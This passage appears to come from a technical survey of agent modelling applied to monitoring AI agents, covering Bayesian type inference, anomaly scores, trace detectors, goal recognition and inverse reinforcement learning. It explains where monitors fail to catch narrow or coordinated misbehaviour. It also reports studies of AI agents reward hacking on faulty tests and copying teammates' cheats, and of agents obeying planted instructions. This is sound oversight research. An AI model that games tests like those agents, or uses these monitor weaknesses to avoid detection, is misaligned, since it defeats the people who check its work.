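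*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2016) tested whether priors matter in the long run. It compared ten ways of setting them on 78 small games, in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions and rank the four possible outcomes from 1 to 4. One player was a program that reasoned about types, using a list of nine randomly generated types and the opponent's true one. The program played each game ten times against each of three kinds of opponent, with one exception. The first kind had a randomly generated type and played for 100 rounds. The other two learned from the program's moves and played for 10,000 rounds, but only in the 48 games where the learner had no action that was best whatever the program did.

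The program often identified its opponent within three to five rounds, and usually within 20, but the priors still made a statistically significant difference to its payoffs thousands of rounds later. Different priors led to different opening moves, the opponent adapted to those moves, and the game settled into a different pattern. The effect was small, at least in the three examples that Albrecht and colleagues plot first, where average payoffs differ by at most about 0.2 on the four-point scale. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because the program could find ways to recover from a bad opening. In other cases it increased the effect, because differences between the types that would appear only much later began to affect the first move.

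Unlike a monitor that only watches, one that intervenes can affect what it observes through its early actions. If it starts out suspicious and sends every invoice from X to a person, it will never see what the agent would have done with them, so its suspicion cannot change.

The researchers also found that some automatic methods had consistent effects. A prior that favoured the types most profitable for the program tended to raise its payoffs, because it made the program open in a way that steered the opponent towards profitable play. It would be a mistake to copy this in monitoring, where it would mean assuming that agents are good because that is convenient. The prior should estimate how common each type is, and the company can account for how much it fears a type when it chooses the alarm threshold.

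### When the beliefs become correct

Albrecht and colleagues extend Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 result to settings where the environment also changes. They prove that type-based reasoning eventually gives correct predictions if the agent's type is fixed, the true type is on the list and every listed type has a prior above zero. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes.

A monitor can predict an agent's behaviour correctly without knowing its type. The paper's example is an opponent that cooperates as long as you do. Each time you defect, it may switch permanently to defecting, with probability 0.1 if it is one type and 0.5 if it is the other. After the switch, both types behave identically, so further observation can't distinguish them. The invoice monitor is in the same position as long as supplier X sends nothing.

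The company could send the agent a test invoice from X. If the agent paid without checking, the biased type would become 13 times as probable relative to the careful type. If it checked, the ratio would fall to three eighths. Some type-based programs plan such tests by calculating how much each of their own actions would reveal. Albrecht and Stone warn in their survey that a test can also change the tested agent's behaviour.

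### When behaviour may change

The proof assumes a fixed type, but an agent may read a planted instruction and behave differently from then on. A monitor that updates by multiplication is slow to register the change. Suppose the agent checks twenty ordinary invoices in a row and then stops checking. The monitor will not rate it more likely to be hasty than careful until it has paid six in a row unchecked. Without the earlier checks, two would have been enough.

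A simple remedy is to mix some of the original priors back in before each action, so that no type becomes too improbable to recover. If the monitor replaces 5% of its belief with the priors each time, three unchecked payments are enough. However, the monitor never becomes quite as certain about an agent that really is consistent.

Albrecht and colleagues study a more drastic change, adding the likelihoods instead of multiplying them. This can handle an agent that switches at random between always doing A and always doing B. Multiplying would rule out both types once both actions had appeared, whereas adding finds the share of time the agent spends as each type. They prove that adding works if, over time, the types stop choosing the same actions and stop choosing at random. Otherwise it can fail badly. If the agent always does A, and the list also includes a type that picks A or B with equal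 probability, adding settles on a probability of two thirds for the true type and one third for the other, however long the monitor watches.

The condition fits language-model agents poorly because they choose at random and their types overlap. In the invoice example, adding would be useless because a truly hasty agent could handle thousands of ordinary invoices and its posterior probability of being hasty would still be about 8%, where it started.

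Adding likelihoods did well, though, in an experiment with people. For his thesis, *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, Albrecht (2015) had 427 visitors to a science exhibition play either rock-paper-scissors or the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. Each visitor played 20 rounds against a program that estimated their type and 20 against one that counted past moves. The first program used only six handwritten types for rock-paper-scissors and five for the prisoner's dilemma. It added likelihoods over the last six moves, giving the *k*-th most recent move a weight of 10 − 0.05(*k* − 1)³, and ignored older moves.

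In rock-paper-scissors, the program with types won 53.7% of its games, compared with 44.0% for the one that counted moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores were about equal, but in more than 28% of games the program with types and its human opponent both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds. This never happened with the other program. Albrecht attributes the rock-paper-scissors result to faster recognition of changes, and estimates that people kept to one type for only about 2.5 rounds. That estimate comes from the program's beliefs, which were designed to forget quickly, so it may overstate how often people changed. He also acknowledges that the experiment didn't always follow the usual protocols for human subjects.

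A monitor may watch several agents whose types depend on one another. For example, copies of one model that have all read the same planted instruction will probably all misbehave. Albrecht and colleagues give a rule that keeps a probability for every combination of types, and it can learn such patterns under the same conditions as the adding rule. With ten types and five agents, it must keep 100,000 probabilities, compared with 50 if each agent is tracked separately.

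### When the wrong types are good enough

No list will contain an exact copy of a real agent, so it matters how wrong the types can be before they lead to worse decisions. In a small example from Albrecht and colleagues, a program has to choose the same action as another player, who alternates left, right, left, right. The program considers two types, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each predicts only about half the moves, but both predict right in the second round, so the program succeeds by then whichever type it considers more likely. If its only type instead alternates right, left, right, left, the program always picks the opposite of the other player's move, though it predicts a match every time.

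To make this precise, they compare the program with an ideal version that always knows the true types. The strongest guarantee they consider is that both versions have the same chance of finishing the task within any given number of steps. They prove that this holds if the task moves from stage to stage with the same probabilities for both versions. A designer can check this condition with existing software, but only for agents whose true behaviour is known. The types can be wrong about some actions, as long as the errors don't change how the task unfolds.

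In practice, a program can do well with types that only roughly match the agents it meets. Albrecht tested a program on a simulated task in which three agents collect eight items on a grid. None of the four simple types on its list matched the other agents exactly. Some of those agents had a shorter range of sight than the listed types, and others learned as they went. Over 1,000 runs, the program completed 83% of its tasks, compared with 73–75% for three programs without types. Six human players completed every task. The program also earned more than twice as much per step as the programs without types, and more than three times as much when it gave more weight to recent actions. This was partly because the learning agents often ended up behaving like types on the list.

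For the invoice monitor, a small error in the hasty row is harmless. If the agent skips 35% of checks rather than the listed 40%, the company would still want a person to look. But no type on the list describes an agent that favours supplier Y, and the monitor may assign a very high probability to careful or hasty anyway.

### Trained classifiers

A monitor can also use a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign a label such as "careful" or "biased" to a run. The activation probes described earlier are classifiers. Many classifiers in the older literature were for video games. In one example from Albrecht and Stone's survey, Weber and Mateas took recorded StarCraft games played by experts and labelled each with one of six strategies. They then trained standard learning algorithms to predict the strategy from the times at which the player first built each kind of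 unit.

A classifier doesn't need a probability for every action, which is a big advantage with language-model agents because nobody can write down how likely a hasty agent is to send one particular email. It can also use evidence other than actions, such as the wording of the agent's reasoning. But it needs many labelled runs of every type, and a company may have thousands from careful agents and none from biased ones. Simulation can supply the missing runs. Spronck and den Teuling produced training data for the game Civilization IV by having computer players with known preferences play each other. A company could similarly instruct a model to favour supplier X and record what the model does, though an agent that follows such an instruction may behave differently from one whose bias came from training.

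Classifiers are harder to update during a run. A Bayesian monitor can update after each action, but a classifier trained on complete runs may do badly on half of one. Laviers and colleagues dealt with this in a football game by training a series of classifiers, each for a longer stretch of play than the one before. To add a type, a Bayesian monitor needs one new row, which it can apply to the actions it has already logged, while a classifier usually needs new examples and more training. Albrecht and Stone name classification among the families of methods that often can't handle changing behaviour. There are exceptions, such as a classifier for simulated robot soccer that adds a new class when none of the old ones fits.

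The two methods can work together if the monitor treats the classifier's output as evidence rather than as a posterior. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of careful and biased runs and gives a new run an 80% chance of being biased. That evidence favours biased by four to one, but the priors in the invoice example favour careful by 45 to one, so careful is still about 11 times as probable. The monitor shouldn't multiply in a new score after every action, though, because the scores after the tenth and eleventh actions rest on almost the same evidence.

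## Predicting an agent's next actions

The invoice monitor can learn an agent's policy directly from its actions, which Albrecht and Stone call *policy reconstruction*. It then doesn't need a listed type for an agent that favours supplier Y. This method can capture almost any behaviour, but it needs more data. The designer has to decide which parts of the history the predictions should depend on and how to turn them into a probability for each action.

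### From tallies to neural networks

The simplest method is to count the agent's past actions, as in fictitious play. Suppose the invoice agent has handled 200 invoices and paid 22 of them unchecked. A single tally gives an 11% chance that it will pay the next one unchecked. But 20 of the invoices came from supplier X, and the agent paid 13 of those unchecked, compared with 9 of the other 180. Separate tallies for X and for everyone else give 65% and 5%. These forecasts are *conditional* on the supplier, and they show a bias toward paying X's invoices unchecked that can't be seen in the single tally.

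Anything in the history can serve as a condition. One program in Albrecht and Stone's survey predicts a computer user's next command from the previous one, and others use the last few actions of every agent present. Each extra condition splits the data further, so some tallies have very few entries. If a new supplier has sent three invoices and the agent paid all three unchecked, a raw tally gives a 100% chance that it will pay the fourth unchecked. One remedy is to start each tally with a few imaginary observations, as some poker programs do in a more general form. With one imaginary case of each of the three actions, the estimate is (3 + 1) / (3 + 3), or 67%. Another poker program starts with the action probabilities of a perfectly rational player and shifts them towards the opponent's observed frequencies during play. A monitor could start with the tallies of other agents built on the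 same language model.

If a prediction depends on the last *n* observations, and each can take *m* values, a monitor needs a separate probability distribution for each of up to *m*ⁿ histories. With ten kinds of tool call, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible histories of three calls and a million of six. At 20 examples per history, the monitor would need at least 20 million tool calls to estimate all the distributions for six-call histories. If the agent's choice also depends on text it has read, *m* has no useful limit.

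Some methods choose the conditions automatically. One keeps a tally for every subset of the last *n* observations, discards the subsets whose predictions are too uncertain, and predicts with the most certain one that remains. A prediction based on a combination that has occurred only once will look certain, so a monitor that used this rule would need a minimum count. Another method tries progressively shorter histories and uses the shortest one whose predictions stay close to those of the longest.

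*Case-based reasoning* predicts an agent's next action from what it did in similar past situations, so it doesn't need an exact match. In robot soccer, for example, two situations are similar if the ball and the players are in similar positions. For the first invoice from a new supplier, the monitor might find three similar invoices in its log, with similarity scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If the agent checked the first two and paid the third unchecked, the chance of an unchecked payment, weighted by similarity, is 0.5 / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 25%. The result depends heavily on how the designer measures similarity. A measure that compares only amounts and dates will miss an agent that treats one supplier differently.

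Tallies work badly when an early event matters for the rest of a run. Suppose the agent checks invoices until a manager complains about delays, and never checks again. A tally of the last five events no longer includes the complaint after five more events. A *finite automaton* can represent this behaviour with two states, one for before the complaint and one for after, each with its own action. Carmel and Markovitch, whose work Albrecht and Stone describe, wrote a program that learns such automata from observed actions. When the current automaton predicts an action wrongly, the program adds states or connections until it fits again, looking for the smallest automaton that does. This learning problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time. The program would also have to keep changing the automaton for an agent that chooses at random, so some later work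 uses automata that give each action a probability.

A neural network replaces the separate tallies with a single function fitted to all the observations. It can therefore make a prediction for a history that was not in its training data, though the prediction may be wrong. It also needs a lot of data, and a monitor has very little about an agent it has just started observing.

### The theory-of-mind network

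Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, dealt with this shortage by training one network on many agents. During training the network learns what the agents have in common, and it then needs only a few observations to adjust to a new one. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for people's ability to work out what others want, believe and intend. The network has three parts:

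- The *character network* reads records of the agent's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum describes what is distinctive about this agent.
- The *mental-state network* reads the current episode so far, along with the character description, and produces a second list of numbers for the agent's present state of mind.
- The *prediction network* combines both lists with the current situation. It outputs a probability for each next action, and also forecasts which object the agent will take and where it will go.

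All the experiments took place in small grid worlds, where agents walk around walls and collect objects. For agents that moved at random with fixed preferences, such as usually going left, the network's forecasts came close to the best that Bayesian inference could achieve. The trained network acted as a prior and the character description as a posterior, so forecasts were worse for agents from a different population than the one the network was trained on. Among agents trained by reinforcement learning, the network separated two groups of agents without memory that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following walls on the right and another that followed walls on the left.

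The best-known result comes from a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use with children. Sally puts a toy away and leaves, someone moves the toy, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. In the grid version, an agent sees its favourite object but has to visit another square before collecting it. When it reaches that square, the objects sometimes swap places. If the swap happens within two squares of the agent, the agent can see it and is much less likely to go back to the old spot, but if it happens further away, the agent goes back as if nothing had changed. The network was given the whole grid, including every swap, yet it correctly predicted that the agent would act on its outdated belief. It did so even when its training data contained no swaps.

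A monitor needs the same skill to predict that an agent will wipe a live database because the agent mistakes it for a test copy. But the grid was a much easier setting. Distance largely determined what an agent could see, but the network learned only a blurred version of that limit. The network also had a complete view of the grid, whereas a monitor rarely sees everything in the agent's environment. In a further experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the network to output an agent's beliefs directly. The training data had to include the agents' own reports of their beliefs, and the researchers expected the method not to scale, partly because such reports are hard to get outside the laboratory.

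### Newer predictors

Theory-of-mind networks are still in use, but usually as one component of a larger system. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) use one in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. They group simulated partners by how well the partners play with one another, and train a specialist teammate for each group. When the program meets a new partner, a network predicts the partner's intentions in human-readable terms, such as picking up an onion. The program finds the group whose intentions match best and plays as that group's specialist. This worked better than a single generalist trained with all the partners, and the advantage grew with the number of training partners. The method combines two approaches, using learned predictions to choose from a list of types.

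A language model can predict an agent's actions without being trained on that agent. The monitor gives it the trace so far and asks for the probability of each possible next action. The model can use file names, error messages and instructions, which the older methods could not interpret. Its probabilities may be unreliable, as they were in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. A designer can check them by restoring a saved trace, having the agent choose its next step 100 times without carrying it out, and counting the choices. If the agent chooses to delete a branch 12 times and the monitor's estimate was 1%, the estimate is much too low.

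A developer could use such repeats instead of a predictor, because a copy of the agent with the same input has the same policy. But the repeats take a lot of compute, and they can mislead the developer if something in the input has corrupted the agent. A copy that reads the same planted instruction will probably obey it too, so the repeats will show that the dangerous action was likely, which is no reason to allow it. If the developer deletes the suspicious text and repeats the step, the difference in how often the copies take the action shows how much the text changed the agent's behaviour.

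### Predicting from a partial view

Most of these methods assume that the modeller can see what the other agent sees and does. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) describes a method that needs this information only during training. An *encoder* condenses the modeller's own observations and actions into a short list of numbers, and a *decoder* tries to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions from that list. During training, the researchers compare the reconstruction with the other agent's full record and adjust both parts to reduce the errors. Afterwards they discard the decoder. The encoder has learned which parts of the modeller's own observations and actions are informative about the other agent, so it can work without the other agent's record.

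The method was tested in three games, with ten fixed policies for the other agents in each. In one game, two agents gather food on a 20 × 20 grid. The modelling agent sees only four squares in each direction, while the other agent sees the whole grid. Agents with the encoder generally scored higher than agents without it, and in some cases about as high as agents that had the other agent's full record throughout.

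The same approach could suit a monitor like Claude Code's, which doesn't read the results of the agent's tool calls. The developer could train it in a test environment that logs those results, then deploy it without access to them. It might learn, for example, that an agent that opens a web page and abruptly changes its plan has probably read an instruction there. But the encoder can recover only information that affects something the monitor can see, and it learns those effects from the agents in its training data.

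The value of a forecast also depends on the situation. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) compare two programs that learn to compete with an opponent for food on an 11 × 11 grid. Fog hides everything more than two squares away, or more than five in the easier version. One program has a network that predicts where the opponent is heading. The researchers train this network on where the opponent actually went, which they check after each game.

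On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, a fair share is 3.5. When both programs had trained successfully, the one with the forecast collected 0.64 more pieces per game in thick fog and 0.41 more in thin fog, against the opponent it had trained with. Against a new opponent that was looking for food, it collected 0.31 more in thick fog and 0.52 more in thin fog. It gained almost nothing against an opponent that headed for whatever food was nearest to the program itself. Petran and Edelkamp explain that this opponent's destination depends on the program's own position, which the program already knows. The forecast also made little difference on a map with plenty of food close together, because a program that lost one piece could easily find another.

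The researchers then tested the trained program with the forecast blanked out. Against the familiar opponent, its score fell from 3.33 to 2.23 in thick fog and from 3.50 to 3.02 in thin fog, so it had relied on the forecast more when it could see less. In settings where training was unstable, part of the advantage remained without the forecast, which means that the forecast had helped the program learn rather than helping it choose moves. These figures are rough because there were only three training runs per setting, and some of the drop may have occurred because the program had never received a blank input in training.

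Designers of monitors could borrow the blindfold test by replacing the agent model's predictions with a constant. If the monitor's decisions get no worse, the monitor isn't using the agent model for anything important.

### Scoring departures from normal behaviour

A monitor can use predictions to raise an alarm without any list of bad types. It learns the policy of normal runs as a baseline, then measures how far a new run departs from it. One standard measure is *surprise*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the baseline gave to an action:

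surprise = −log₂ P(*a* | *H*)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and halving the probability adds one bit. If the careful type is the baseline for the invoice agent, the scores are:

| Action | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Check the order | 0.80 | 0.32 bits |
| Refer to a person | 0.15 | 2.74 bits |
| Pay unchecked | 0.05 | 4.32 bits |

The monitor can add up the scores over a run. A careful agent averages 0.88 bits per invoice, and a biased agent averages 3.04 bits per invoice from supplier X, so ten invoices from X total about 30 bits for the biased agent and 9 for the careful one. An agent that favoured supplier Y in the same way would also total about 30 bits on ten of Y's invoices, even though nobody had listed that type.

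A monitor that averages its scores over all suppliers can miss a bias involving only one of them. If X sends one invoice in twenty, a biased agent averages 0.99 bits per invoice, and random variation would hide the difference from 0.88 until the agent had handled several hundred invoices. A separate score for each supplier would show the bias after a few invoices from X. Free text is also a problem, because any particular 200-word email is extremely improbable. The monitor can score the kind of action instead, such as "email to a customer", but then it ignores the email's content.

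Surprise also measures how rare an action is, not how harmful it is. An agent that suddenly refers every invoice to a person gets a high score but does no damage. Misbehaviour that is common in the baseline will look normal, so a monitor that used Goodfire's benchmark runs as its baseline would hardly react to reward hacking.

### Two detectors for agent traces

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from normal traces, using only logs of an agent's tool calls and their results. It uses the order of the calls to infer which tools depend on which, and cuts each trace into short units. A language model then summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to the orthopaedics department. The system flags a new trace if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions.

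The test data came from two simulated agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits purchase requests. For each, the researchers generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and the other half contained a familiar sequence that didn't fit the circumstances. As baselines, five language models judged the traces without the learned rules. The main score was F1, which combines the precision *P* and the detection rate *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). The baselines scored between 0.51 and 0.87. With the rules, the same models scored between 0.74 and 0.97, and each improved on both tasks.

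For some models, the rules raised F1 but also increased false alarms. With GPT-OSS-120B on the hospital task, the detection rate rose from 78% to 97%, but the published scores imply that the false-positive rate also rose, from about 2% to about 8%. With DeepSeek-V3, the detection rate rose to 96% and the false-positive rate fell to about 3%. In an attack exercise at a technology company, the system caught 132 of 140 traces with deliberately disturbed sequences. In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file led an agent that searches for security flaws to write its report before running its checks.

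In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to classify traces as normal or abnormal and to identify the first wrong step, so that the agent could go back to that point without starting again. They made the abnormal traces by inserting an error at a chosen step of an expert trace and having a language model continue from there. Some errors made the task fail, some wasted steps, and in the rest the agent carried on when the task was already finished or impossible. The expert traces came from five areas, including mathematics, programming and web browsing. The full dataset has 63,484 traces, half of them abnormal.

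The trained model reached an F1 of 81.8%, averaged over the normal and abnormal labels. The best of four baselines, the same model without the training, reached 70.4%. The trained model scored 54% on locating and describing the error, while no baseline scored more than about 9%. The largest baseline had only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much a leading model would gain from this training. When the classifier was trained on only four of the five areas, it scored 83.1% on the fifth, tasks in simulated physical environments, almost as high as the 83.8% it reached after training on all five.

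Both sets of results depend on artificial errors. In the TrajAD data, a language model wrote the rest of each abnormal trace after the inserted error, while the normal traces kept their original endings. A classifier could therefore detect and locate errors by noticing where the style changes, and this would work just as well in a new domain. Human reviewers of 500 examples agreed with about 95% of the labels, but this doesn't show which clue the classifier uses. The concern with TraceAegis is that the benchmark contains two kinds of anomaly and the system has a check designed for each.

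Neither method of making errors would produce an agent like the biased one in the invoice example. Even careful agents occasionally pay supplier X without checking, so a rule learned from normal traces might allow the biased agent to skip the check every time. Surprise scores can catch this agent because they add up over many payments.

### Several agents at once

A monitor of several agents can keep a separate model of each, but it can multiply their probabilities only if the agents choose independently. Suppose ten copies of the invoice agent use the same supplier list, and on one day in twenty a fault in the list makes all of them skip their checks. Each separate model correctly predicts a 5% chance of skipping. Multiplying these predictions gives a chance of about one in ten trillion that all ten skip on the same day, when the true chance is one in twenty. The total surprise is then 43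 bits instead of 4.3, so the monitor treats a fault in the list as overwhelming evidence against the agents.

Separate models can also miss coordinated behaviour. Albrecht and Stone point out that one team member's actions, seen in isolation, may be uninformative or misleading about the team's goal. For example, one agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder, and another might send the folder's contents to a contractor. Each step looks routine unless the monitor considers both together.

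The direct remedy is to treat the group as a single agent whose action is the combination of everyone's actions. The computation this requires grows quickly with the size of the group, since ten agents with three actions each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. If they form two teams of five that act independently of each other, the monitor can use two smaller models with 3⁵ = 243 combinations each.

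Agents can also affect one another without a joint plan, by reading one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, counting each session of a model as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told them not to write code specially for the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent could still cheat by making its code return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected.

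Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could read a file of its teammates' earlier submissions, labelled by whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Some agents cheated before there was anything to copy, and Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions about how the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, while without it, 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated when the file was empty.

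In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents copied cheats marked as accepted far more often. But even a rejected cheat shows agents a method that works, and honest code could never pass the faulty test. Warnings from honest teammates were more effective when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

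Vaid then placed a single cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the team experiments because, apart from the planted agent, Vaid did not control which neighbours cheated. On the second problem, no agent cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

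How often an agent cheats also depends on the model. The first 14 experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Later ones found the same pattern in other OpenAI models and two small open models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A monitor therefore can't assume that a rate measured on one model applies to another.

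The team experiments also show why a monitor that predicts cheating more accurately can be worse at flagging it. If the baseline is an agent working alone, with a 7% chance of cheating, a cheat scores 3.8 bits of surprise. If the monitor accounts for the shared file and predicts a 94% chance, the same cheat scores only 0.09 bits. The monitor should therefore keep scoring agents against honest runs, and use the more accurate prediction to decide which agents to check next, starting with those that have opened the file.

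## Inferring what an agent is trying to achieve

The two flight-booking agents behaved identically until one airline raised its fares. Given the agents' goals, a monitor could have predicted how their behaviour would then differ, but it would have had to infer those goals by working out what purpose would explain each agent's actions.

### Comparing plans

*Goal recognition* means inferring from some of an agent's actions which of several candidate goals it is pursuing. Many early programs needed a library of ready-made plans for each goal. In 2009 and 2010, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner replaced the library with a *planner*, a program that finds the most efficient sequence of actions from a starting point to a goal. They assumed that agents rarely take detours, so an action on the most efficient route to a goal is evidence for that goal, and a detour is evidence against it.

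For each candidate goal *G*, the monitor runs the planner twice. One run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the other finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The monitor subtracts the second cost from the first and turns the difference, Δ, into a likelihood:

P(observed actions | *G*) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ))

The scale β expresses how strictly the monitor expects the agent to act efficiently. If β is 0, every goal gets a likelihood of 0.5, so the actions give no information about the agent's goal.

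Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a page on the company's website, and the agent opens the customer database. The monitor considers two goals, counts each step as a cost of 1 and sets β to 1:

| Candidate goal | Steps if it opens the database | Steps if it doesn't | Δ | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the customer list | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 |
| Repair the page | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0.27 |

With equal priors, the posterior probability is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%, for copying the list and 23% for repairing the page. But equal priors make little sense here. If one agent in a thousand tries to copy the list, opening the database raises the probability of copying only from 0.1% to 0.3%.

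Further steps can add to the evidence. Suppose the agent also exports the table and compresses the file, which together make the page repair four steps longer than necessary. The likelihood under the innocent goal falls to 0.018. If Δ for copying the list is still −2, the posterior rises to about 5%. A likelihood can't exceed 1, so strong evidence has to come from actions that fit the innocent goal badly. This is a problem with language-model agents, which often open files just to look around. A monitor that expects them to be efficient will flag many of them as suspicious. It can also miss an agent that takes the harmful step on the way to an innocent goal, because that step may add no detour.

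Planning is also slow in the worst case, and the monitor has to do it twice per goal. A faster method uses *landmarks*, the actions that every plan for a goal must include. For example, an agent can't get the list out of the company without some step that sends data outside. The monitor works out the landmarks for each goal once, then scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already taken. Both methods need a formal description of what every action requires and changes. Researchers have written such descriptions for puzzles and logistics problems, but nobody has one for everything an agent can do with a web browser and a command line.

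### Language models as goal recognisers

Language models learn a lot in training about what actions are for, so they might recognise goals without a planner. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, without examples or extra training ("zero-shot"), on standard planning problems such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. Each prompt contained the formal description of the problem, the candidate goals (about 14 on average) and some of the agent's actions, in order. The model gave each goal a probability, and its answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest probability, alone or tied.

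| Share of actions seen | Landmark method | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, did best among the language models. Its lead over the landmark method when given 10% of the plan came partly from naming more goals per problem, 4.9 on average compared with 1.3. GPT-4o was no more accurate with the whole plan than with 10% of it. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour whichever goal was listed first. Qwen often returned nothing.

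Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models have knowledge of these domains but differ in how well they can combine evidence as it accumulates. The amount of reasoning may explain part of the difference. GPT-OSS wrote roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4 and 900 for GPT-4o. The prompt also didn't mention that the list of actions might have gaps. Some models identified an action as impossible given the earlier ones, and either gave up or scored every goal equally. A monitor's designer could fix this by adding a sentence about possible gaps to the prompt.

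The benchmark also makes the task easier than monitoring in one important way, because the true goal is always on the list.

### From behaviour to rewards

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a *reward function* that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, and it doesn't need a list of separate goals. A reward function gives each outcome a number. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies this function and the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total. An inferred reward function can express trade-offs, such as how much extra an agent will pay to fly with its favourite airline.

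Early versions assumed that the agent always chose the best action. Brian Ziebart and colleagues relaxed this in 2008 with the *maximum-entropy* form, in which better options are more likely but worse ones still occur:

P(choice) ∝ e^(reward of the choice)

The name comes from the formula's derivation. Many patterns of behaviour could have the same averages as the observed one, such as the same average fare. The formula picks the most random of these, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages.

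Suppose a booking agent repeatedly chooses between a seat on airline A and a cheaper seat on a rival airline. Its reward might be *b* for flying with A, minus *a* for every $100 of the fare. When A costs $100 more, the agent books A 73% of the time. The formula gives that percentage when A's reward is higher by 1, so *b* − *a* = 1. This equation fits both an agent that ignores price (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) and one that cares about it (*a* = 1, *b* = 2).

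Now suppose A costs $200 more on another route and the agent books A half the time. The two rewards must then be equal, so *b* − 2*a* = 0. Together, the equations have only one solution, *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. This agent dislikes high fares but treats a seat on A as worth an extra $200.

### Why behaviour doesn't settle the goal

The second route settled the matter only because the example assumed so much. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, noted that a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The maximum-entropy form avoids this answer, because under it an agent with no preferences would choose at random. But many other rewards still fit the behaviour equally well. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, as does doubling every reward and assuming the agent is twice as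 careless.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that any reward function can explain an agent's observed behaviour, if paired with a suitable way of planning. Behaviour results from the reward function and the way of planning together, and an observer sees only the resulting behaviour. The agent could be perfectly rational and want what it did, or perfectly irrational and want the opposite, always picking the worst action for its purpose.

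Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out these silly ones, because they are about as simple as any. A true account of an agent with real goals and particular weaknesses may well be more complicated.

Suppose the booking agent only wants low fares but wrongly believes that A's rival charges $200 for luggage. When A costs $100 more, the agent thinks A is $100 cheaper and books it 73% of the time. When A costs $200 more, the agent thinks the prices are equal and books it half the time. The agent that treats A as worth an extra $200 would book A at the same rates, at these fares and all others. Observing more routes will therefore never distinguish the two agents, although one has an improper preference and the other needs a correction about luggage fees.

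A monitor therefore has to assume something about an agent's planning or beliefs, but the assumption can be modest. It could assume that the agent believes its tool results unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a tool result in the trace shows that the rival carries luggage free, the agent is much less likely to hold the mistaken belief. Observers of humans rarely have such a complete record of what someone has read.

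Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can in principle identify an agent's goal by placing it in a range of environments designed for that purpose. Their result assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its reward perfectly and has the same reward in every environment. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models.

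### When the agent misreads its situation

Arghal and colleagues tested this on a simple task. They showed GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square, one move at a time. Some grids had a locked door, so the model had to collect a key first, and it always succeeded. In other grids, the researchers removed the door but left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key.

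An observer using inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that the model values keys. The researchers suggest another explanation, that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model's behaviour doesn't establish whether the key is a minor goal or the cause of a recurring mistake, which is the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann described.

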